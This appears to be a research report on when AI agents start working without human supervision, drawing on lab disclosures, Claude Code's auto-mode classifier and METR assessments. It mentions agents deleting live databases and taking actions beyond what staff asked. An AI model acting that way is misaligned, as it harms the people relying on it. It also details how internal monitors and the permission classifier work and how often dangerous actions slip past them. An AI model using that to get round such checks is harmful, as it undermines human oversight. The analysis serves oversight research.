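# Leading and lagging indicators of AI agent autonomy, and the order in which they appear

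## What leading and lagging indicators are, and what counts as an unsupervised agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. A person can supervise an agent closely, approving each action before it happens, or give it a task without watching it work. Agents increasingly work without close supervision, though this shift is faster in some fields than in others. Much of it happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot measure it, but they can see signs of it, such as a developer changing a default setting, an agent deleting a customer's database or an insurer rewriting a policy.

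Some signs that AI agents are becoming more autonomous appear early, and others appear late. Economists have sorted signs of recessions and recoveries by timing since the 1930s, and call them leading, coincident and lagging indicators. Applying their scheme to AI agents first requires fixed definitions of "agent" and "unsupervised", because without them no one can say what leads what.

### Agents and the ways to supervise them

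Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of an agent and compare two developers' definitions. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic defines it as a language model that directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions require independence, which makes them awkward to use in measuring it, since a system under tight control would not be counted and every system that was counted would be autonomous by definition.

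*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, avoids the problem with a plainer definition: an agent is an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. This leaves the amount of supervision to be measured. This report uses "agent" in this broad sense from here on. Some researchers use stricter definitions for good reasons. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, change things on a computer and cope with vague instructions. The catalogue is useful on what prominent products allow, but it leaves out the most tightly controlled systems, so it cannot show how common tight control is.

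People generally supervise agents by approving each action, by watching and interrupting, or by reviewing the work afterwards, though some do none of these. When it was studied, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and the interruption rate doesn't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

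Watching an agent does little good if no one can intervene. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, five offer a "watch mode" for live oversight of critical actions, and 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four act autonomously but have no documented stop control.

Programmers often review an agent's work afterwards. The software engineer Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes the usual practice as handing over a bounded task, staying near enough to interrupt, and then relying on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots. At the other extreme, agents run without any human involvement. On six of the business platforms in the index, a new email or a database change can trigger an agent, which then does the whole task.

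In this report, an agent's work is unsupervised when no person approves its actions beforehand or watches them as they happen. Reviewing the work afterwards does not make it supervised, because by then the email has gone out or the payment has cleared. If an agent writes code overnight and a programmer reads it in the morning before releasing it, the writing was unsupervised but the release was supervised. Review by another AI does not count as supervision either, though it may well catch more problems than a tired person would. Osmani mentions one such arrangement, a feature of OpenAI's Codex that passes the final approval of borderline actions to a separate reviewer agent.

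### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows the finer steps between full control and none most clearly. It grades an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user, and illustrates every role with one example in which the model, tools and request stay the same. The agent shares the user's computer and can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks for help in working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

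At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code, but acts only when the user asks. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, assigns the reading to the agent and does the data analysis. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

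At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and carries out the research, and asks the user which areas of literature deserve a closer look. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over the work. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck or needs approval, such as when it reaches a login screen, lacks an access key or is about to take a consequential step. It shows its plan for information only, picks a format for the final report and asks for a yes or no. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who receives the finished report with code analysis and figures. Observers can read the activity log, but their only control is an emergency off-switch.

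Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a crude one can operate at level 5 on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from the power to act. An agent that can call only a calculator has little power to act, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. Forecasters therefore can't infer less supervision from better models alone. Anthropic found in its own data that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang.

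The roles do not correspond exactly to supervised and unsupervised work. Operators and collaborators supervise nearly everything. A consultant may leave the agent alone for long stretches between questions, and an approver signs off on the login and the payment but does not see hundreds of smaller decisions. An observer who follows the log live, ready to stop the agent, is supervising by the definition above, while an observer of the same product who never opens the log is not. Feng and colleagues raise as an open problem that disengaged users may approve actions without reading them. These approvals still formally count as supervision, so any statistic built on approvals will overstate how much supervision takes place.

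A product's label is a poor guide to how people use it. When Staufer and colleagues applied the five autonomy levels to real products, they placed ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business platforms sat at levels 1 to 2 while a person was building the agent and often at 3 to 5 once it was running. ChatGPT Agent alone ranged from 2 to 4. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues) proposes scoring the code that runs an agent for its impact and oversight. This takes fewer resources than observing people, but it can show only what oversight the software provides for, not whether anyone exercises it.

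### Leading, coincident and lagging

The economic terms "leading" and "lagging" indicator go back to a government request in 1937. In May of that year the American recovery from the Great Depression stopped, and a steep recession followed. Late that summer Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau Jr. asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, which statistics would best indicate when the recession would end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns answered in six weeks, using data the NBER had collected since the 1920s, and the bureau published their list in May 1938. According to Moore (1983), in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, the recovery began the next month, and its first signs appeared in the list's leading indicators. Moore's own 1950 version also covered downturns and sorted 21 series into leading, roughly coincident and lagging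 groups.

A *leading* indicator moves before the thing of interest, a *coincident* indicator moves with it, and a *lagging* indicator moves after it. Employment and industrial production rise and fall with the economy because they are more or less the economy itself. Building permits rise months before construction spending because builders take out a permit before they start work. Moore (1983), in *Why the Leading Indicators Really Do Lead*, explains that many leading indicators record decisions, which take time to have their effects. Decisions that are easier to reverse also tend to come earlier. Manufacturers, for example, tend to lengthen the working week before they hire, since overtime commits them to less than a new employee does. Building permits are still one of the ten components of the US leading index, according to *Conference Board Leading Economic Index July 2026* (2026), a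 release from the Conference Board, a business research group. The release puts the index's average lead at about seven months.

Whether a series leads or lags depends on which of its movements one means and what it is compared with. Mitchell and Burns arranged some seventy series by their average lead or lag at the end of recessions, and Moore (1983), in *When Lagging Indicators Lead*, recalls that several series on bond yields stood at both the top and the bottom of the list. A fall in yields tends to lead a recovery, because cheaper credit helps to bring it about. A rise tends to come some time after the recovery begins, as demand for loans grows. A building permit leads spending on construction but lags the purchase of the plot. Similarly, an insurer's new clause about AI might come well after agents began to work alone in programming but before they do so in hospitals.

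Mitchell and Burns could check their series against successive recessions, but the move to unsupervised agents is happening for the first time. Any order observed in it is therefore a single case, which is not yet enough to establish a regular pattern.

### The target

The target that every indicator leads or lags is *the share of agent work in a given field that runs unsupervised*.

The definition specifies "in a given field" because agent use is very uneven across fields. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that Anthropic sampled from its public programming interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A figure for all fields combined would mostly reflect programming, and bookkeeping could change completely with almost no effect on it. The word "share" also matters, because if many cautious new users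 adopt agents, the share can fall even as the total hours of unsupervised work rise. Something similar may have happened to a related measure in early 2026. The longest Claude Code turns became shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests a doubling in the number of users as one explanation.

The same study gives a rough first estimate of the target, for one company's models. Of almost a million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 27% did not. Human involvement was lower on hard tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). These figures come from an AI classifier that sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, and "in some way" is a looser test than approving or watching. Both suggest that the unsupervised share was above 27%. But some customers may have had people checking actions later, where Anthropic could not see them, which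 would make the share lower. The sample also counts tool calls, so it gives extra weight to work that takes many small steps, such as editing files.

Direct measurements are so rough that most of the evidence has to be indirect, and it comes in two forms. An *indicator* is a quantity measured repeatedly, such as the share of sessions on auto-approve. A *signpost* is a single dated event that marks a stage, such as a changed default or a first court ruling. Indicators can show how fast change is happening. Signposts are easier to find and date, but a single signpost may reflect only one company's or judge's choice.

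### When it happened and when it became known

Every sign has two dates, the day of the event and the day the public learned of it. The time between them is the *disclosure lag*, which can be long even where the statistics are good. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) dated the start of the US recession to December 2007, nearly a year earlier. Leading indicators can be late too. The Conference Board had to estimate the building permits figure for its *Conference Board Leading Economic Index September 2025* (2025) because the Census Bureau had not published it in time.

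With agents, the reporting lag can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose that in January a software company starts letting agents change its internal systems with nobody watching. In April a rival releases a product with auto-approve switched on by default and announces it the same day. In October the software company describes its January practice in a research report. Anyone who dates these events by when they were reported will conclude that the product default came six months before internal use, when internal use came three months before the default.

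Event dates are needed to establish what leads to what, and public dates to judge whether a sign was useful as a warning. In the invented example, internal use is a leading sign with a lead of three months, but its disclosure lag of nine months means it became public too late to serve as a warning.

### Six kinds of sign

The signs for comparison fall into six kinds, which differ in who acts and in how the public finds out.

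| Kind of sign | Who acts | Example of a signpost | How it usually becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | AI companies, with their own staff and models | A company lets agents run research tasks without step-by-step checks | The company reports it, when it chooses to |
| Product defaults | Developers, who set them; users, who keep or change them | A coding agent gains a setting that skips approval | Release notes, often the same day |
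| Incidents | Agents, and the people who deployed them | An agent deletes a live database | The victim, the developer or a researcher reports it |
| Contracts | Companies that write terms for customers and partners | A payment company sets rules for purchases by agents | The company publishes its terms |
| Insurance | Insurers and brokers | An insurer adds an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy | Policy wordings and filings with regulators |
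| Court cases | Claimants and judges | A court decides who answers for an agent's action | Court records |

If agents follow the same pattern as building permits and construction, developers' decisions should come first and the responses of insurers and judges last, since courts rule on disputes that arise after something has gone wrong. This order may not hold, because an insurer can write an exclusion before it has paid any claims, and an agent can delete a database on its first day without supervision.

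## Internal use: agents doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use agents to build their next models. The agents write code, launch experiments and watch training runs for faults. In September 2026, both companies published detailed figures on this work. If agents first work unsupervised at the companies that develop them, these figures should show it early. They need careful reading, because each company chose its own measures and relied on AI for much of the grading.

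### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers the share of the company's AI research and development (R&D) that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The first measurement uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET is a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI's researchers found O\*NET's entries too vague for work at an AI company, so they listed more than sixty tasks of their own and rated each from 0 to 5.

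| Level | Part played by AI | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | Do everything |
| AL1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work much as before |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
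| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous: does the task from end to end | Little or no involvement |

The AL scale measures who does the work, and only indirectly who supervises it. Moving from AL3 to AL4 is therefore not the same as moving from supervised to unsupervised work. At AL4, a person may approve only the finished output, so much of the task may have run unsupervised. The same can happen at AL3 if someone hands the agent a large chunk of work and leaves while it runs.

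To apply the scale, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind an automation level.

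In February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of the work. Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, collected the figures for the following months: 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. By August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A year earlier most of it had been at AL2.

When Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff, they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, which suggests that even people who know the work find the levels hard to tell apart. This matters because the headline figure depends on the boundary between AL3 and the next level, "leads". In August roughly two-thirds of the work was at AL3, so a modest change in working habits could move a lot of it up to "leads" within a few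 months. Random rating errors should partly cancel out across 378 categories, but a consistent tendency of Claude to overrate itself would not.

If the same rater scored every month, a constant bias could not by itself produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its level. The task list is also a concern because it comes from July. If Anthropic applied it to earlier months, the comparison leaves out any work that had disappeared by July.

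AI's role also varies widely between kinds of work, which the overall figure doesn't show. In Epoch AI's own ratings, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code. Choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release are all at level 1. Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a similar gap at one company. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, but people kept a large advantage in choosing goals. Staff had also been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude's work improved, which is probably right, but staff would also make fewer corrections if they were checking the work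 less closely.

An agent that "leads" a task at AL4 may be doing routine coding, so the 26% figure can't show that companies are increasingly handing important decisions, such as safety assessments, to agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, draws that inference from the figure. But it also judges decision-making to be the part of AI research that companies have handed over least, behind execution and review.

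### Thirty thousand agents and fifty human reviews

Anthropic's second measurement relates more directly to supervision. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, too many for staff to approve one by one, and Anthropic relies on two automated monitors to check them.

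The first monitor checks every action before it runs, to stop fast, irreversible harm such as an agent copying the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It blocked about one action in 47,000, and people review each blocked action within a week. The second monitor checks transcripts of the agents' work afterwards for signs of slower harms, such as a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in a thousand. Classifiers then sort the flags by seriousness, and about 50 transcripts a week reach a human reviewer.

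Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these numbers that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. The arithmetic is correct. A flag rate of one to two per thousand implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so 50 reviews cover at most one in a million. But the estimate leaves out blocked actions. At one block per 47,000 decisions, a billion decisions a month produce roughly 21,000 blocked actions, many more than the 200 or so flagged transcripts that people read in the same time.

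More importantly, the estimate leaves out what researchers see of the agents they launch themselves. Neither monitor records this, though it may well be the largest part of human oversight at Anthropic. The figures show that central safety checking is almost entirely automated, but not how many of the 30,000 agents had a person following their work.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's own reporting that people escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal coding runs for review. This is higher than Anthropic's rate, but the two companies may be counting different units.

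### OpenAI's agent-workdays

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) put the total runtime of agents in OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of runtime. Before June, the agents' total runtime had been less than the human working time. The ratio had reached 5.7 by 18 November, when OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

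OpenAI's agents run for more than three workdays for every day its researchers work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 hours of runtime for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents working at once, including subagents, which other agents start. The ratio measures runtime, although Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as research output. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in six hours. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, accordingly rejects the idea that research has become three times faster.

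Counting code raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An analysis of the figure by Kwa, a researcher at the independent AI evaluator METR, focuses on work other than coding. Suppose that such work took half of a researcher's time before agents arrived, and that every result needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could at most double the number of results. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that much of the extra code was of a kind nobody had thought worth writing before. Anthropic does report some code of this kind, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up.

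Runtime does not measure lack of supervision either, since a person could approve every step of an agent that runs all day. But the ratio does limit how closely people can watch. A researcher who spent all their time watching one agent at a time would see about a third of the runtime at a ratio of 3.1, and less than a fifth at 5.7. This is a rough bound, because people can loosely follow several agents at once. Still, unless the agents often stopped for approval, most of the runtime added between August and November probably went unwatched.

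OpenAI's figures on task success are more useful to a forecaster. In the November report, agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) explains that this figure covers tasks the agents finished without human help. Results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

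Longer tasks still needed steering. According to the September report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. This figure is hard to combine with the 46% because it covers only longer, successful tasks. As with customers' interruptions, someone may have been watching even when no one intervened.

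Agents at OpenAI, like those at Anthropic, mostly did execution work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text and code they generated, although their use for technical help and for monitoring runs grew noticeably between January and August. People still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### What METR could and could not confirm

Before the September figures appeared, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

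From August to October METR had much better access, including internal data, unreleased models' benchmark scores and interviews with staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

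Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models have improved faster on an index that combines many benchmarks. Their scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the ratio fell to 1.4. The lower ratio is more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and was partly catching up, but it is too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

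METR attributed the speed-up mainly to AI helping researchers. It found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This is consistent with Anthropic's finding of no work at AL5, and METR did not have to rely on the company's own account.

Readers can check little of this themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and indicated where they depended on redacted material, but it accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even with full access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities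 and safety, before METR had reached any conclusions about the split.

The assessment is thus fairly good evidence that agents speed up research at Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about supervision, because the pace could double whether researchers watch their agents closely or hardly at all.

### Why developers can move first

A developer can use a model before anyone else can buy it. Anthropic's chart of code output, for example, marks the date when staff gained access to its Mythos Preview model separately from the model's release. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points to large computing budgets as a second advantage. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. By November the highest spending had reached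 $23,000 a day, an amount few other employers would spend on one person's tools.

Staff at these companies also know the models' weaknesses and can build tools to limit them. They don't need a customer's agreement, and when an agent ruins an internal experiment, the company bears the loss and tries again. By contrast, a bank that wants to let an agent move its clients' money first has to settle who will pay for mistakes.

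Speed is also a strong motive for removing human steps. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As agents do more of a process, the remaining human steps take up a larger share of its total time, so removing one saves proportionately more. Suppose a job needs eight hours of agent work and two hours of human review. Halving the review saves a tenth of the total time. If the agent's work shrinks to one hour, halving the review saves a third. In June, Anthropic expected human review to become the bottleneck once Claude wrote code faster than people could read it. An automated Claude reviewer was already reading every proposed change to the company's code.

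Competition also gives companies a reason to drop human checks, because a company that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't. But companies sometimes accept delay, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in the summer of 2026 after a security incident.

### Why outsiders learn of it late

According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies disclose internal use voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. Subtracting the event dates from the publication dates gives the disclosure lags.

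| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of the code Anthropic merges | May 2026 | June 2026 | One month |
| Work led by Claude jumps from 3% to 12% | May 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Four months |
| Agent runtime at OpenAI overtakes human working time | June 2026 | 6 September 2026 | Three months |
| OpenAI's ratio reaches 3.1 | Mid-August 2026 | 6 September 2026 | Three weeks |
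| Work led by Claude reaches 26% | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | One month |
| OpenAI's ratio reaches 5.7 | November 2026 | 18 November 2026 | Under three weeks |

The most recent levels became public within weeks, but the two turning points took months to become public. In July 2026, a forecaster could have known that Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, but not that the share of work Claude led had quadrupled in a single month.

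Future lags may be shorter. Anthropic wrote that companies should minimise "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). It will publish the measures regularly and plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). OpenAI also intends to continue reporting, while protecting its proprietary information.

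These are promises, and the companies can change the measures or stop publishing them. Anthropic released its first figures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and a steep curve helps make the case for one. The timing is no reason to think the figures are wrong, but a company with a different aim might have published different ones.

### How far internal use predicts use elsewhere

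Agent use grew faster in OpenAI's research organisation than in its other teams. Among researchers, the heaviest tenth of users spent more than ten times as much as the median. How much work people hand to agents therefore depends heavily on the kind of task and on their willingness to run many agents at once, not only on whether they work at an AI company.

Internal use should predict outside use best in commercial programming, where other companies do similar work and can check it with similar tests. Outside use could still lag well behind, because other companies lack the labs' budgets and early access to models. Anthropic's research on its customers suggests that the lag depends partly on habit. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases.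 Customers were apparently using more of the autonomy that existing models could already handle, which reduced the deployment overhang.

The link is weaker for other work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its office. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. This result is significant because research and writing about AI is closer to a developer's work than nursing or bookkeeping is. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as cited by Globaia, found that fewer than 10% of organisations had deployed agents in most business functions.

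Both sets of internal figures come from companies that want to automate AI research and have organised themselves to do it, so practice at other developers, such as Google DeepMind, may differ. It is also not yet possible to calculate from these figures how many months internal use is ahead of customer use, because Anthropic measures its own work in automation levels and its customers' work in minutes and approvals.

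## Product defaults: how Claude Code moved from asking each time to automatic approval

Changes to a product's settings are easier to date than changes inside an AI company, because the company has to tell its customers about them. In 2026, Claude Code went from asking the user to approve each command to letting an AI classifier decide. Anthropic also published data on how customers behaved before the switch, which helps show whether a new default makes people supervise agents less or is introduced after many have already stopped checking.

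### The sequence

Claude Code at first asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file. Users who tired of this could either confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, or turn off every prompt with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but laborious, since users must configure each new capability, and the flag as unsafe in most situations.

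Anthropic launched a compromise, auto mode, on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier checks actions before they run, instead of the user. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intent was unclear, and said administrators could disable the feature.

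In July, Cat Wu of Anthropic told a conference audience that "almost every single person" at the company used auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

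| Step | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| The longest uninterrupted turns nearly double | October 2025 to January 2026 | 18 February 2026 |
| Auto mode launches as an option for Team customers | 24 March 2026 | Same day |
| Half of command-line users have rules that let some shell commands run without asking | June 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| Nearly all Anthropic staff use auto mode | By July 2026 | July 2026 |
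| Auto mode becomes the default on Pro, Max and Team plans | 14 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| Auto mode becomes the default in most Claude apps on those plans | Late October 2026 | 22 October 2026 |

The changes to the defaults became public about a week before they took effect, so their disclosure lag was negative. Figures on user behaviour came out a month or more after the behaviour they measured. A forecaster who follows only release notes will see the company's decisions promptly but miss the user behaviour that came before them.

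### Why Anthropic stopped asking

Prompts work as a safeguard only if people read them. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens after dozens or hundreds of prompts, when people stop paying attention to what they approve. When Anthropic described the design of auto mode, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which shows that they pushed back when they had something worth reading.

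Many users also avoided the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers toward switching off the checks.

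### How auto mode decides

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, go ahead immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control lets the user review and undo them. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Users can exempt specific commands with narrow rules, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the check.

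The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic tuned this step to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the classifier looks again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured what the second look costs and gains:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Claude Code for Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
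| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had asked for | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases, though they are from real work.

The classifier has to check whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. If a user asks Claude to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) and Claude starts deleting them from the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion. It is irreversible, and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated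 something the user had said as consent.

To make the classifier harder to manipulate, Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive, and the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate probe scans those pages and files and warns the agent about anything suspicious. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

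This report counts a session in auto mode as unsupervised unless someone is watching it, because the classifier is not a person. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who examined every action carefully.

### Customers' habits before auto mode

Anthropic's February 2026 study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which span thousands of customers but can't be linked into sessions. It also uses data from Claude Code, where researchers could follow whole sessions, but only in one product used mostly for programming. The researchers could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

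Uninterrupted work is measured by the length of a turn, which runs from the moment Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Turns at the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly flat, so the increase reflects the most ambitious uses of the product.

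The finding that full auto-approve rises with experience is based on users who signed up after 19 September 2025. The rate passed 40% at 750 sessions, and users who had reached that point by the time of publication had averaged about five sessions a day. Anthropic attributes the rise to trust building steadily. That may be right, but people who use a coding agent this heavily probably differed from casual users at the start, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of experience from those initial differences.

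Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that some of these users were following the work closely. Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which someone could notice without following closely.

Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 11% of cases it stopped to get approval before acting. Some of the remaining human supervision therefore depends on how often the model stops for user input. If a developer trained its next model to stop less often, supervision would fall even if the settings and users' choices stayed the same.

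One reason for the relaxed attitude, according to the study, is that only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The most autonomous activities included routine system checks and meeting reminders, but also cryptocurrency trades. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real or simulated.

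### Time horizon: how long a task a model can complete

The study's data show how much autonomy people gave Claude Code. Judging whether it could have handled more requires a measure of capability. The most widely cited one is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% success rate on it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. With *t* for the human time, the curve can be written as

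p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

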